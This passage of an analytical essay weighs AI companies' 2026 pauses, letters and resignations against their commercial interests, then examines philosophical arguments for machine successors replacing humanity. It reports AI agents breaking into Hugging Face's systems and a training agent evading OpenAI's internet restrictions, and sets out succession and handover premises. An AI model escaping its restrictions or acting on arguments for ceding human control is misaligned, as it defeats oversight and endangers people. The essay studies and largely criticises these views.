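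This is a version of the argument that careful people should build AI first, and here it supported exactly what was in Anthropic's commercial interest. We therefore can't tell from the decision whether Anthropic's leaders believed the argument or merely found it convenient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors, as one would expect if the leaders' reasoning really depended on what rivals do. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word and now expected it to make only efforts that would not interfere much with its business plans.

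### Asking everyone to slow down

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and Willison later found 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development.

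In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that the letter's signatories were asking for the means to coordinate in future, not for anyone to slow down yet. Signing was fairly safe for an employee whose chief executive or chief scientist had signed. The companies also had some reason to want common rules, because the government was already intervening. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

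Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would be better off if both cooperated. A company in that position could sincerely want an agreement and still be unwilling to slow down without one. It could also call for an agreement it expected never to happen, without giving anything up. We can't tell from the letter which is true.

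On 12 September, Amodei (2026) took up the letter's theme in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had behaved like "a fanatically devoted collective". He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

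These dangers and the benefits Amodei hoped for both concern people alive today, so a reader with no interest in the far future could accept his argument about each. He described the benefits in personal terms. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on standards and a pace of development, and finally their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step without waiting for others. Amodei thought that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, belief and interest hardly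 conflicted, because slowing every company equally keeps the leading one ahead.

Amodei also wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Anthropic's promise to pause was therefore in force when he thinks a pause would have achieved little. The company dropped the promise less than seven months before he announced that slowing down had become necessary.

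Critics suspected that the proposals were good for Anthropic. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dismissed the more detailed plan that Amodei published in November as "regulatory capture", which means getting the government to adopt rules that favour one's own company. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his reasoning that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with a single family of models can absorb but a business that makes many small custom models cannot. If an audit cost $10 million, for example, Anthropic could cover it with less than an hour and a half of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

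Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had reached a similar conclusion about the September essay. He believes Amodei is sincere, but writes that despite his fears, Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf thinks all the proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would require rivals to adopt testing practices that Anthropic already has. He also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent for long when the company could hire them for several times their pay.

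A rule can protect the public and also help the company that proposed it. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models, especially ones that people can download and alter, so a proposal to regulate them may be sincere. But because a rule can serve both purposes, a company's support for regulation is poor evidence of its motives. What Anthropic and OpenAI gave up while their rivals were free to carry on is better evidence. On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, and by the end of November Congress had passed no new law.

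### Delays that companies accepted alone

OpenAI was the first to stop some of its work. On 18 August 2026 it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold. The company gave two main reasons: the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

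OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Avoiding that expense and delay would have helped it release models sooner. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason for caution, because its agents had just broken into another company's servers and a second break-in could have brought lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. We therefore can't credit the pause to fear of extinction alone.

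Anthropic's behaviour that month also counts against an explanation based on belief. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to be more careful, yet OpenAI was the one that paused. A recent and embarrassing accident seems to have influenced these decisions more than either company's founding philosophy.

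Although OpenAI slowed some work, it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after the announcement. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that within a week of the release, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His statement is more credible than a general appeal for regulation because it was awkward for a chief scientist to publish just after a product launch.

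The August measures did not prevent another escape. In September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts this as OpenAI's second pause in three months. It lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). As in August, the company stopped after something had gone wrong, and it could have done so out of commercial prudence.

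Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain in that way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation and described steps the company was taking alone. The main step was to postpone the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. He wanted more time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

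Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, were moving to safety and security. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His rivals had not promised to wait. A day earlier, Constantin writes, Google DeepMind had attributed Gemini's latest leap to self-improvement.

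Of all these decisions, this is the most likely example of fear of catastrophe leading a company to give something up. It also fits badly with Anthropic's argument in February. If the least careful developers set the pace whenever a careful one pauses, they could also set it during a six-week pause in November. Amodei could reply that six weeks is too short for Anthropic to lose its place near the front, but then the February argument is about how long to pause and does not rule out pausing alone.

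The delay may have cost Anthropic little. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early that day, at $98.85, compared with an offering price of $83. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster. Anthropic also used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and a company with no fear of extinction would want to do that too.

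Amodei recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, but his own company, Anthropic, adopted a wait of 14 days. Reuters took the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is a scathing response to Amodei's new essay. In September, Häggström had compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 is more accurate, and he still wants the car to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that the most dangerous period will take six more generations of Claude, so a 14-day wait for each would add up to only twelve weeks. Amodei still thinks stopping is "both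 infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Resigning, staying and going public

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes a statement in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Staying was better for him financially. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Coxon left about ten weeks before the company's stock market debut. Resigning is stronger evidence of belief than signing a letter, because the person gives up the job whether or not anyone else follows.

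Evan Hubinger, who estimated the danger at above 10%, agreed with Coxon but stayed. As head of alignment work, he may reasonably think he reduces the risk more from inside, whereas Coxon was helping to make models more powerful. Whether the same fear leads someone to resign can depend on what their work does. But if people like Coxon leave and are right about the danger, the colleagues who remain will on average be more willing to accept it.

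Some commentators were skeptical of the affair. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation. It would have been odd for Anthropic to do so, since Coxon accused it of recklessness just as it was preparing to sell shares. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of geniuses whose creations are too powerful for ordinary people to understand, and that it now seems to believe the myth itself. He observes that reporters rarely asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, even though Coxon was a junior researcher of 27. Ball may be right about the origins of the fear, but people act on mistaken fears as readily as on accurate ones, so his criticism concerns whether the danger is real more than whether Coxon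 gave up his job because of it.

On 18 November Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the promise Anthropic had dropped in February. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). People with opposite hopes for the future could therefore agree about Anthropic's conduct.

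Most signatories risked little, since they did not work for the company they criticised. Anthropic's decision is more revealing. It could have postponed the sale of its shares, as Karpf thought a sufficiently worried chief executive would, but it went ahead. Money from the sale can pay for safety research, and an executive who believed that careful people should build AI first would want the careful company to be well funded. But public shareholders will also expect growth, and may make a long pause harder to choose. The argument for careful people building AI again favoured the same choice as commercial interest, so the sale is weak evidence that Amodei put commercial ambition ahead of his fears and no evidence that he lacked them.

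### Handing over power

No one making these decisions gave up revenue or risked their company to bring about a posthuman future. The November report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) came closest to describing such an aim. Mills writes that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Court proceedings had also revealed an old slide that described the company's vision for a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

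In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd" and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. In earlier remarks quoted by Mills, he said that we should turn some "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but also that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

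Even if the report describes the employees accurately, it shows only that they hold an opinion about the distribution of power after superintelligence. A person could hold that opinion and still want years of testing first, as Adelstein does. Mills doesn't name any model that Anthropic released early or any test that it shortened for the sake of a handover.

The industry's public statements on this subject are also unreliable, and are likely to overstate support for human control. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately dislike talk of handing decisions over to AI because they fear it will feed a political backlash. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, have both defended human control in public. VandeHei and Allen report that on 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed shared limits on how much more intelligent than humans a superintelligence may become.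 These may be sincere convictions, but a company worried about public anger would want its executives to express them either way.

### Comparing the decisions

The table compares what fear of an AI catastrophe recommended in each case with what commercial interest recommended.

| Date | Decision | Fear of catastrophe | Commercial interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman | Uncertain, since the directors cited distrust | Keep Altman | Altman returned within days |
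| February 2026 | Anthropic reviews its promise to pause | Keep it, unless careless rivals would gain | Drop it | Anthropic dropped it |
| July 2026 | Employees' letter on pacing | Sign | Little against signing | Over 1,100 signed, without agreeing to slow down |
| August and September 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | Pause | Keep up with rivals, but avoid another break-in | Pauses of two weeks and eleven days |
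| September 2026 | Coxon and Hubinger choose whether to stay at Anthropic | Leave, or stay to make AI safer | Stay | Coxon left and Hubinger stayed |
| September 2026 | Amodei's first call to slow down | Slow everyone | Mixed, since common rules could favour Anthropic | Outside evaluators at Anthropic, but no new law |
| November 2026 | Anthropic goes public despite the statement calling it unsafe | Wait, unless the money makes AI safer | Go public | Anthropic went public |
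| November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next model | Delay | Start training | A delay of at least six weeks |

Fear most clearly acted as a restraint in Anthropic's delay and Coxon's resignation, and it probably contributed to OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic's leaders either set their fear aside or found a reason to think it supported the commercial choice when the company dropped its promise and when it chose a wait of 14 days. The companies accepted interruptions of a few weeks but avoided commitments that could have stopped them for much longer. This suggests that executives' fears are real enough to change a schedule but have not yet outweighed their wish to keep competing.

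Concern for the far future may not have motivated any of this. Amodei and OpenAI wrote mainly about hacking, weapons and loss of control, which threaten people now alive. Coxon said companies were gambling with "our lives". Longtermism may have led some of these people to think about AI risk years earlier, and so influenced what they did in 2026, but they did not need it to justify a pause.

The table also has only eight rows, and they are not independent. The Hugging Face break-in helped cause both OpenAI's August pause and Amodei's September essay. Six of the eight decisions date from the second half of 2026, and nearly all concern two companies. The sample probably overrepresents cautious decisions, because a chief executive who delays a model may publish an essay about it, while a manager who quietly cuts a safety test from three months to one does not.

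The reasons people gave may not be their real ones. Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for stock market listings in the summer of 2026, so their statements had to reassure investors, customers and regulators. The absence of a posthuman case from those statements is weaker evidence than its absence from the companies' internal messages would be. We can read such messages from OpenAI's early years because of the lawsuit between Musk and Altman.

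A better test may come soon. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its safety and security in January. If a rival has released a stronger model by then and Anthropic's share price is falling, another six weeks of delay would hurt the company's business far more than the first six did.

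## The case for letting successors take over

None of the companies' decisions seems to have depended on the belief that machines should replace humanity. The belief might still be true, and if it is, human extinction might not be the disaster almost everyone thinks it would be.

Some people want to put AI in charge while humans live on under its rule. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls this view "handoverism" and cites Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. The main arguments for succession go further and support a world in which humans have died out or become a small minority. They appeal to the wellbeing that machines could have, their descent from us, the direction of evolution, and the idea that machines could be worth more than we are.

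### Better lives from the same resources

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017, gives the argument from wellbeing. It has five premises:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that share every morally important feature of ours, such as consciousness and the capacity for love, without our vices or our ageing bodies.
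2. These minds could have much better lives than humans while using fewer resources.
3. Land, energy and materials are finite, so whatever supports humans could support artificial minds instead.
4. When we can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out at a low cost to people now alive.

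Shiller concludes that once we can make artificial successors, we should engineer our own extinction. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation could be much smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial offspring for company.

Shiller defends the principle about future generations by starting from one that few people deny, that we should not make ourselves slightly richer by leaving our descendants much worse off. His example is climate change. A different climate policy would lead to different people being born, so the victims of a bad policy could not say that it had made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If the policy is still wrong, it must be because we should care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. Shiller argues that this gives us reason to raise future wellbeing as well as not to lower it. He adds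 that nearly every important policy has both good and bad effects on the far future, so if only the bad ones counted, we could hardly do anything.

This is a good argument for caring about people who don't yet exist, but it leaves open how much humans would lose by going extinct. Shiller measures that loss mainly by whether the last humans would be comfortable and have company. Even with both, someone who wants grandchildren would lose the chance to have them.

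Shiller also doesn't want to stop anyone from having children, which makes extinction unlikely. If 99% of people chose to have none, the remaining 1% would still be about 80 million people starting families. His argument could therefore justify a world with far fewer humans more easily than one with none. He partly accepts this, since he would allow a token number of humans to survive for the sake of diversity.

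Other critics might say that hardship gives human life its depth, or that we should improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller answers that designers could give artificial creatures whatever hardships turned out to be good for them, such as gambling problems, and that it would be an odd coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery. He expects building new minds to be easier than repairing human bodies, which did not evolve to be easy to repair, and points out that even perfected humans would need farmland. These replies assume that designers will have very fine control over the minds they create, far more than developers of current AI systems have.

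Shiller acknowledges that some readers will find his conclusion so unacceptable that they take it as proof that one of his assumptions is wrong.

### Super-beneficiaries and the 0.01% share

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains how much more wellbeing digital minds could have than humans. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would produce 120 times as much life. Those lives might also be happier. Evolution may have made our pains more intense than our pleasures, because an animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every future chance to reproduce, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Designers could give digital minds pleasures as intense as the worst agony.

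Some of the other routes they describe suggest flaws in theories of wellbeing more than they suggest that machines would live well. If wellbeing means getting what one wants, a mind that wants only that at least fourteen stars exist is already completely satisfied. Few people would give up their place in the world for such a mind. Some philosophers avoid this result by excluding unreasonable preferences.

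It is also unclear what size of mind would produce the most wellbeing from a given amount of resources. If wellbeing grows more slowly than the resources needed to build a larger mind, the most efficient future contains enormous numbers of minds as simple as an insect's. If it grows faster, a few giant minds would be best. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be something of a coincidence if human-scale minds were the most efficient. A successionist who hopes for wise machines could therefore find that total utilitarianism recommends vast numbers of very simple ones. The review essay *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* considers a similar possibility about living insects, that their combined interests might outweigh ours if moral standing depends on sentience.

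*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* includes the objection that Shulman and Bostrom confuse two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. One digital mind might get more wellbeing out of resources than any human could, or digital minds might outnumber us. The distinction matters because governments could deal with numbers by limiting how fast minds copy themselves. Shulman and Bostrom think such limits could be fair. They point out that human societies would also restrict reproduction if people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes.

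Extending ordinary fairness to digital minds without limits could ruin humans. Suppose a state pays each of its 100 million people $20,000 a year, and 100 billion digital minds then gain the same right. The same budget would give each person and digital mind about $20 a year, which might be enough to run a digital mind but not for a human to survive.

Shulman and Bostrom nevertheless prefer their compromise to complete replacement. The table shows how good each division might be on each view, as a share of that view's best outcome. The last row gives Shulman and Bostrom's own estimates. The other rows assume that a year of digital life is as good as a year of human life and uses 1/120 as much energy, and that someone who wants humanity to flourish sees no value in a future without it.

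| Division of resources | For a total utilitarian | For someone who wants humanity to flourish |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | Under 1% | 100% |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | 100% | 0% |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | 99.99% | 90% or more |

Humans lose so little because their billion stars would still make them fantastically rich.

If the two sides instead fight, with even chances and the winner taking everything, each can expect about half of what it wants, which is much worse than the compromise. On these figures, utilitarians should prefer to fight only if their chance of winning is above about 99.99%, and defenders of humanity only if theirs is above 90%.

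The compromise also suits anyone unsure which side is right. Replacing humanity completely would gain a total utilitarian only the last 0.01%, while someone who values humanity would lose everything. If the two views' best outcomes count equally, the compromise is the better choice even if there is only a 1-in-9,000 chance that human survival matters for its own sake. Shulman and Bostrom note that some other methods of handling moral uncertainty would give everything to the super-beneficiaries, but they find it more plausible to set something aside for humans.

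The agreement would be harder to keep than to make. Once super-beneficiaries existed, a simple utilitarian would want humans to hand over their remaining resources, and to perish if they were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to protect the agreement and will design their own successors to do the same. They compare this to how people already protect expensive minorities such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

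They worry that designing minds that are certain to consent might be wrong, just as engineering obedient children might be. But they think the cases differ, because a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences and may have no natural default to use. The compromise therefore depends on people choosing the machines' values carefully before the machines can break it.

### Machines as our descendants

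Moravec described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and compared the machines of his day to newborns in need of parental care. His argument from descent can be put in two premises:

1. AIs are our children, because humans make them and they inherit human culture.
2. Good parents are glad when their children surpass them, and eventually let them take charge.

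If both premises are true, we should be glad for AIs to take charge. Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) supports the first by comparing AIs with humans who may one day live in space. Both would be our descendants, but the humans would have spread through physical space and the AIs through "mind-space", the range of possible minds. The essay argues that before either exists, evolution cannot have given us a general reason to be hostile to one kind and not the other. But we could have other reasons to prefer one kind, such as that it would let us live.

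In a remark quoted by Slashdot, Richard Sutton asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. Most would not, but they have many years to teach the child, and the police can restrain one who grows up to be violent. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that kinship does not guarantee good behaviour, since the Nazis were human too. He would want to give AIs sound values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, as parents try to do with their children.

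*Why I am not a successionist* raises another objection, that AIs may not be our children in the relevant sense. The essay compares human evolution with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. However good the llamas are, they are not the chimpanzees' descendants. The comparison is a little unfair to AIs that learn from human writing, since they inherit far more from us than the llamas did from the chimpanzees.

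The larger problem with Moravec's analogy is that parents make way for their children because they grow old and die, whereas a species need not age, and humanity has no particular date by which it must hand over to anyone. Parents also don't have to leave the world as soon as their children grow up. This suggests that we might have reason to create artificial offspring but not to disappear afterwards. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues only for creating them. He thinks they could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would exist in the universe after we die.

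*Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) includes a story that shows how easily people confuse having descendants with surviving. The host of a Silicon Valley dinner reportedly told his guests, who all worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their minds instead. But uploading would be a way for people to go on living themselves, rather than make way for the next generation.

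### From "will happen" to "should happen"

Sutton also argues that succession is inevitable. He gave Patel four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

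Patel accepted all four, but the first and last are open to question. Countries can agree about one danger without agreeing on how to run the world. They phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer while disagreeing about much else, though superintelligence would be much harder to give up than those chemicals were. Intelligence gives humans power over chimpanzees, but the most intelligent people don't usually run countries. Sutton's conclusion also allows for "augmented humans", so the successors might be people who had improved themselves.

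Even if all four steps are right, the conclusion is only a prediction. The summary of Sutton's lecture *The future of AI* goes further, describing AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". None of the four steps supports this move from what will happen to what should happen. People wear seat belts to delay death even though it is inevitable. Similarly, a person who is certain that some AI will take over one day can still care a great deal about which AI it is and when.

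Sutton has other reasons for welcoming succession. He told Patel that it begins the universe's fourth great stage, after the formation of stars from dust, then planets, then life. He also said that we will understand the minds we design and be able to change them, whereas people have children without understanding how intelligence works. Today's most capable AIs do not yet fit that description, because developers train them on huge amounts of data and cannot explain much of what happens inside them.

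Sutton is also open to change because he thinks humanity's record is poor. Patel replied that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that he would want to know what he was agreeing to. Sutton agreed that succession could turn out badly and said that change should be voluntary. He was considerably less cautious in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, which reports his prediction that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good" for the world.

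Guillaume Verdon's thermodynamic argument for e/acc takes a similar step. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which he wrote with a co-author, it has roughly four premises:

1. Physics favours arrangements of matter that capture more usable energy and convert it into entropy, which means spreading it out until it can do no more work.
2. Life does this well, intelligence does it better, and competitive markets make intelligence more effective still.
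3. Most usable energy lies beyond the Earth, and intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach it.
4. We should follow this "will of the universe".

The first premise draws on the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter can rearrange itself in ways that absorb and disperse energy from its surroundings. Even if he is right, this does not make intelligence the goal, since a forest fire disperses energy very quickly without any intelligence.

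Only the fourth premise is about what anyone should do, and the physics does not support it. One of Verdon's readers imagined a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but refuses on the grounds that the universe wills the nitrogen and carbon in her body to nourish younger living things. The refusal would be monstrous even if the doctor's science were correct. If physics guarantees a future of greater intelligence, nobody needs to hurry it along, and if physics only makes that future likely, people can still decide whether they want it.

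Verdon's commitments should make him wary of an uncontrolled AI. He and his co-author value competition and variety because these help a civilisation adapt, and they oppose top-down control. An AI that escaped, defeated every rival and ran the world alone would leave much less competition than any government regulator.

### Beings of greater value

Dan Faggella doesn't assume that whatever comes next will be good. In Wright (2026), *AI After Us*, a conversation between the two men, one of the topics is which kinds of succession to avoid. His case for a worthy successor has roughly these premises:

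1. Some kinds of being can have more value than others, because of capacities such as richer consciousness.
2. Humans are probably not the most valuable beings possible.
3. AI could become far more valuable than we are.
4. The most valuable beings should determine the future of life.

Faggella says a worthy successor must be conscious and have what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep evolving and generate new kinds of experience. He also speaks of "potentia", which Shapiro tentatively interprets as "the spark of life". The astronomer Martin Rees holds a related view. According to The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, an episode of Faggella's podcast, Rees thinks the true tragedy would be to waste the chance of a more diverse future, rather than to lose our species. The episode's title makes stepping aside conditional on the machines being conscious.

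Philosophers disagree about the first premise. Shulman and Bostrom use "super-patient" for a being whose interests count for more than a human's equally strong interests. Shelly Kagan argues that such beings are possible, because the mental capacities that give humans their moral status could exist to a greater degree. Others hold that humans already have full moral status, which nothing can exceed.

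The step from a being's value to its right to govern is weaker. People do not get extra votes for being more sensitive or inventive. If a machine's suffering mattered more than ours, we would have a strong reason not to hurt it, but no obligation to let it govern. Greater wisdom would be a better qualification for governing, but neither of Faggella's criteria guarantees it, and a conscious, endlessly inventive being could also be cruel.

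Faggella's requirement that we would want the successor to take our place could exclude a cruel machine if we knew it was cruel. But a very persuasive machine might win our approval without deserving it.

### What a good successor would need

In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander imagines two futures ruled by machines. In the optimistic one, AIs live peacefully with humans for a while and then settle the galaxy, where they squabble over politics and make art we could not understand. In the other, an AI with no consciousness and no goal except making paperclips kills everyone and converts the galaxy into paperclips. He expects something in between, and whether he would accept it depends on the details.

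Alexander hopes first that the machines will be conscious. If they feel nothing, the argument from wellbeing fails on most theories, and so does Faggella's. Alexander notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing resembling them. Verdon and his co-author dismiss the fear of unconscious "zombies" by saying that evolution would favour conscious minds, but they offer no evidence, and evolution might just as easily favour a machine that used no resources on feeling. Shiller argues more convincingly that if artificial neurons can do everything ours do, and the resulting creature behaves as we do for the same reasons, it would be hard to deny that it has experiences. This would not settle whether a language model is conscious, because it learns from human writing to describe feelings whether or not it has any.

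Conscious machines could also have terrible lives. Shiller assumes that people will design them to be happy, but companies may care more about how much work the machines do. Shulman and Bostrom describe how owners could keep copying digital workers until wages barely covered the cost of running each one, and delete each mind as soon as a more productive version was available. The result could be an enormous number of short lives. The kind of free competition Verdon recommends would make this more likely.

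Alexander would be more willing to accept successors who were clearly distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a model already run at the same time, but he is unsure whether a society of them would be more like a nation or a hive mind. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that an exact copy might be a new person or only another instance of the same one. This matters to anyone who adds up wellbeing, because if exact copies do not count separately, a million identical happy minds may add no more value than one.

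He also hopes successors would care about art and philosophy. Even the paperclip-making AI would study physics, because physics is useful for making paperclips. But music may be a by-product of how human brains work, and relentless training towards a single goal could leave an AI with no interest in it.

Alexander does not expect humans to merge with AI by default, though merging might seem to avoid these problems by keeping humans involved. He observes that people have never merged with their tools, although surgeons could implant swords in people's arms if anyone wanted this. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone, but now the human adds nothing. A person joined to a superintelligence might be just as unnecessary.

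Before humanity made way for machines, developers would need to know that the machines were conscious, that their lives would go well and that they were distinct individuals, because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards. If developers were 80% sure of each, and these uncertainties were independent, the chance that all three were true would be only 51%. Shiller himself considers it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created artificial minds, although he thinks the moral question would remain.

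Alexander would still have doubts about a successor that met every condition. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with their own hopes, and their technology is better than ours. He thinks even Larry Page would want humans to defeat them. Alexander argues that the aliens would be violating our rights to life, liberty and property, and so cannot be as superior as they believe. The same reasoning applies to an AI that killed everyone to take control, however clever it was.

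### Waiting for a better successor

Alexander concludes that the kind of AI he would trust with the future will not appear by default. He thinks making a successor we could be proud of takes the same work as making one we could trust to decide humanity's fate. A successionist should therefore be appalled by a company that skips alignment research.

Most of the people who argue for succession also set conditions that a hurried takeover would break. Shiller rules out force, Sutton wants change to be voluntary, and Matthew Adelstein (Bentham's Bulldog) wants thorough testing first. In an interview with London Futurists, Faggella discussed a time when the public will realise that the most important political question is whether to create an AI with godlike powers, and under what conditions. A developer who secretly released a dangerous model could not claim support from any of them.

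Most advocates of succession would also lose very little by waiting. A total utilitarian loses almost nothing, as the earlier arithmetic showed, and if succession is inevitable, it will still happen after another decade of testing. Waiting leaves humans able to make way for better machines later, which matters because extinction could not be reversed if the machines proved disappointing. Verdon is the main exception because he wants to accelerate the process, but his case depends on treating a physical tendency as something people ought to promote.

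Rushing to build a successor would be easier to defend if humanity were about to die out anyway. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue in *Human Extinction and AI* that humans have absolute intrinsic value and should be preserved. But they think that if climate change or an incurable virus were about to wipe us out, it might be useful to consider a successor that could carry on what is valuable in us. The essay about the chimpanzees and llamas makes a similar exception for near-inevitable extinction. An imperfect successor might then be better than none. But if the most likely cause of our extinction is an AI that developers built too quickly, building one faster would increase the danger.

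## Reasons to favour human continuation

Some philosophers would think that something had gone wrong if machines replaced humans, even if the transition met every condition that advocates of machine successors set. The machines would be conscious, happy and distinct from one another, they would care about music, and the last humans would have died peacefully of old age. These philosophers disagree about what the problem would be.

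Replacing humanity could involve three wrongs. People now alive could die early. Later generations would never exist. Activities that only humans can carry on would end, possibly including much of what living people have devoted their lives to. A violent takeover by AI involves all three. If people gradually stopped having children, nobody would die early, so an objection to that kind of replacement has to rest on the other two wrongs.

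### Dying out and being gone

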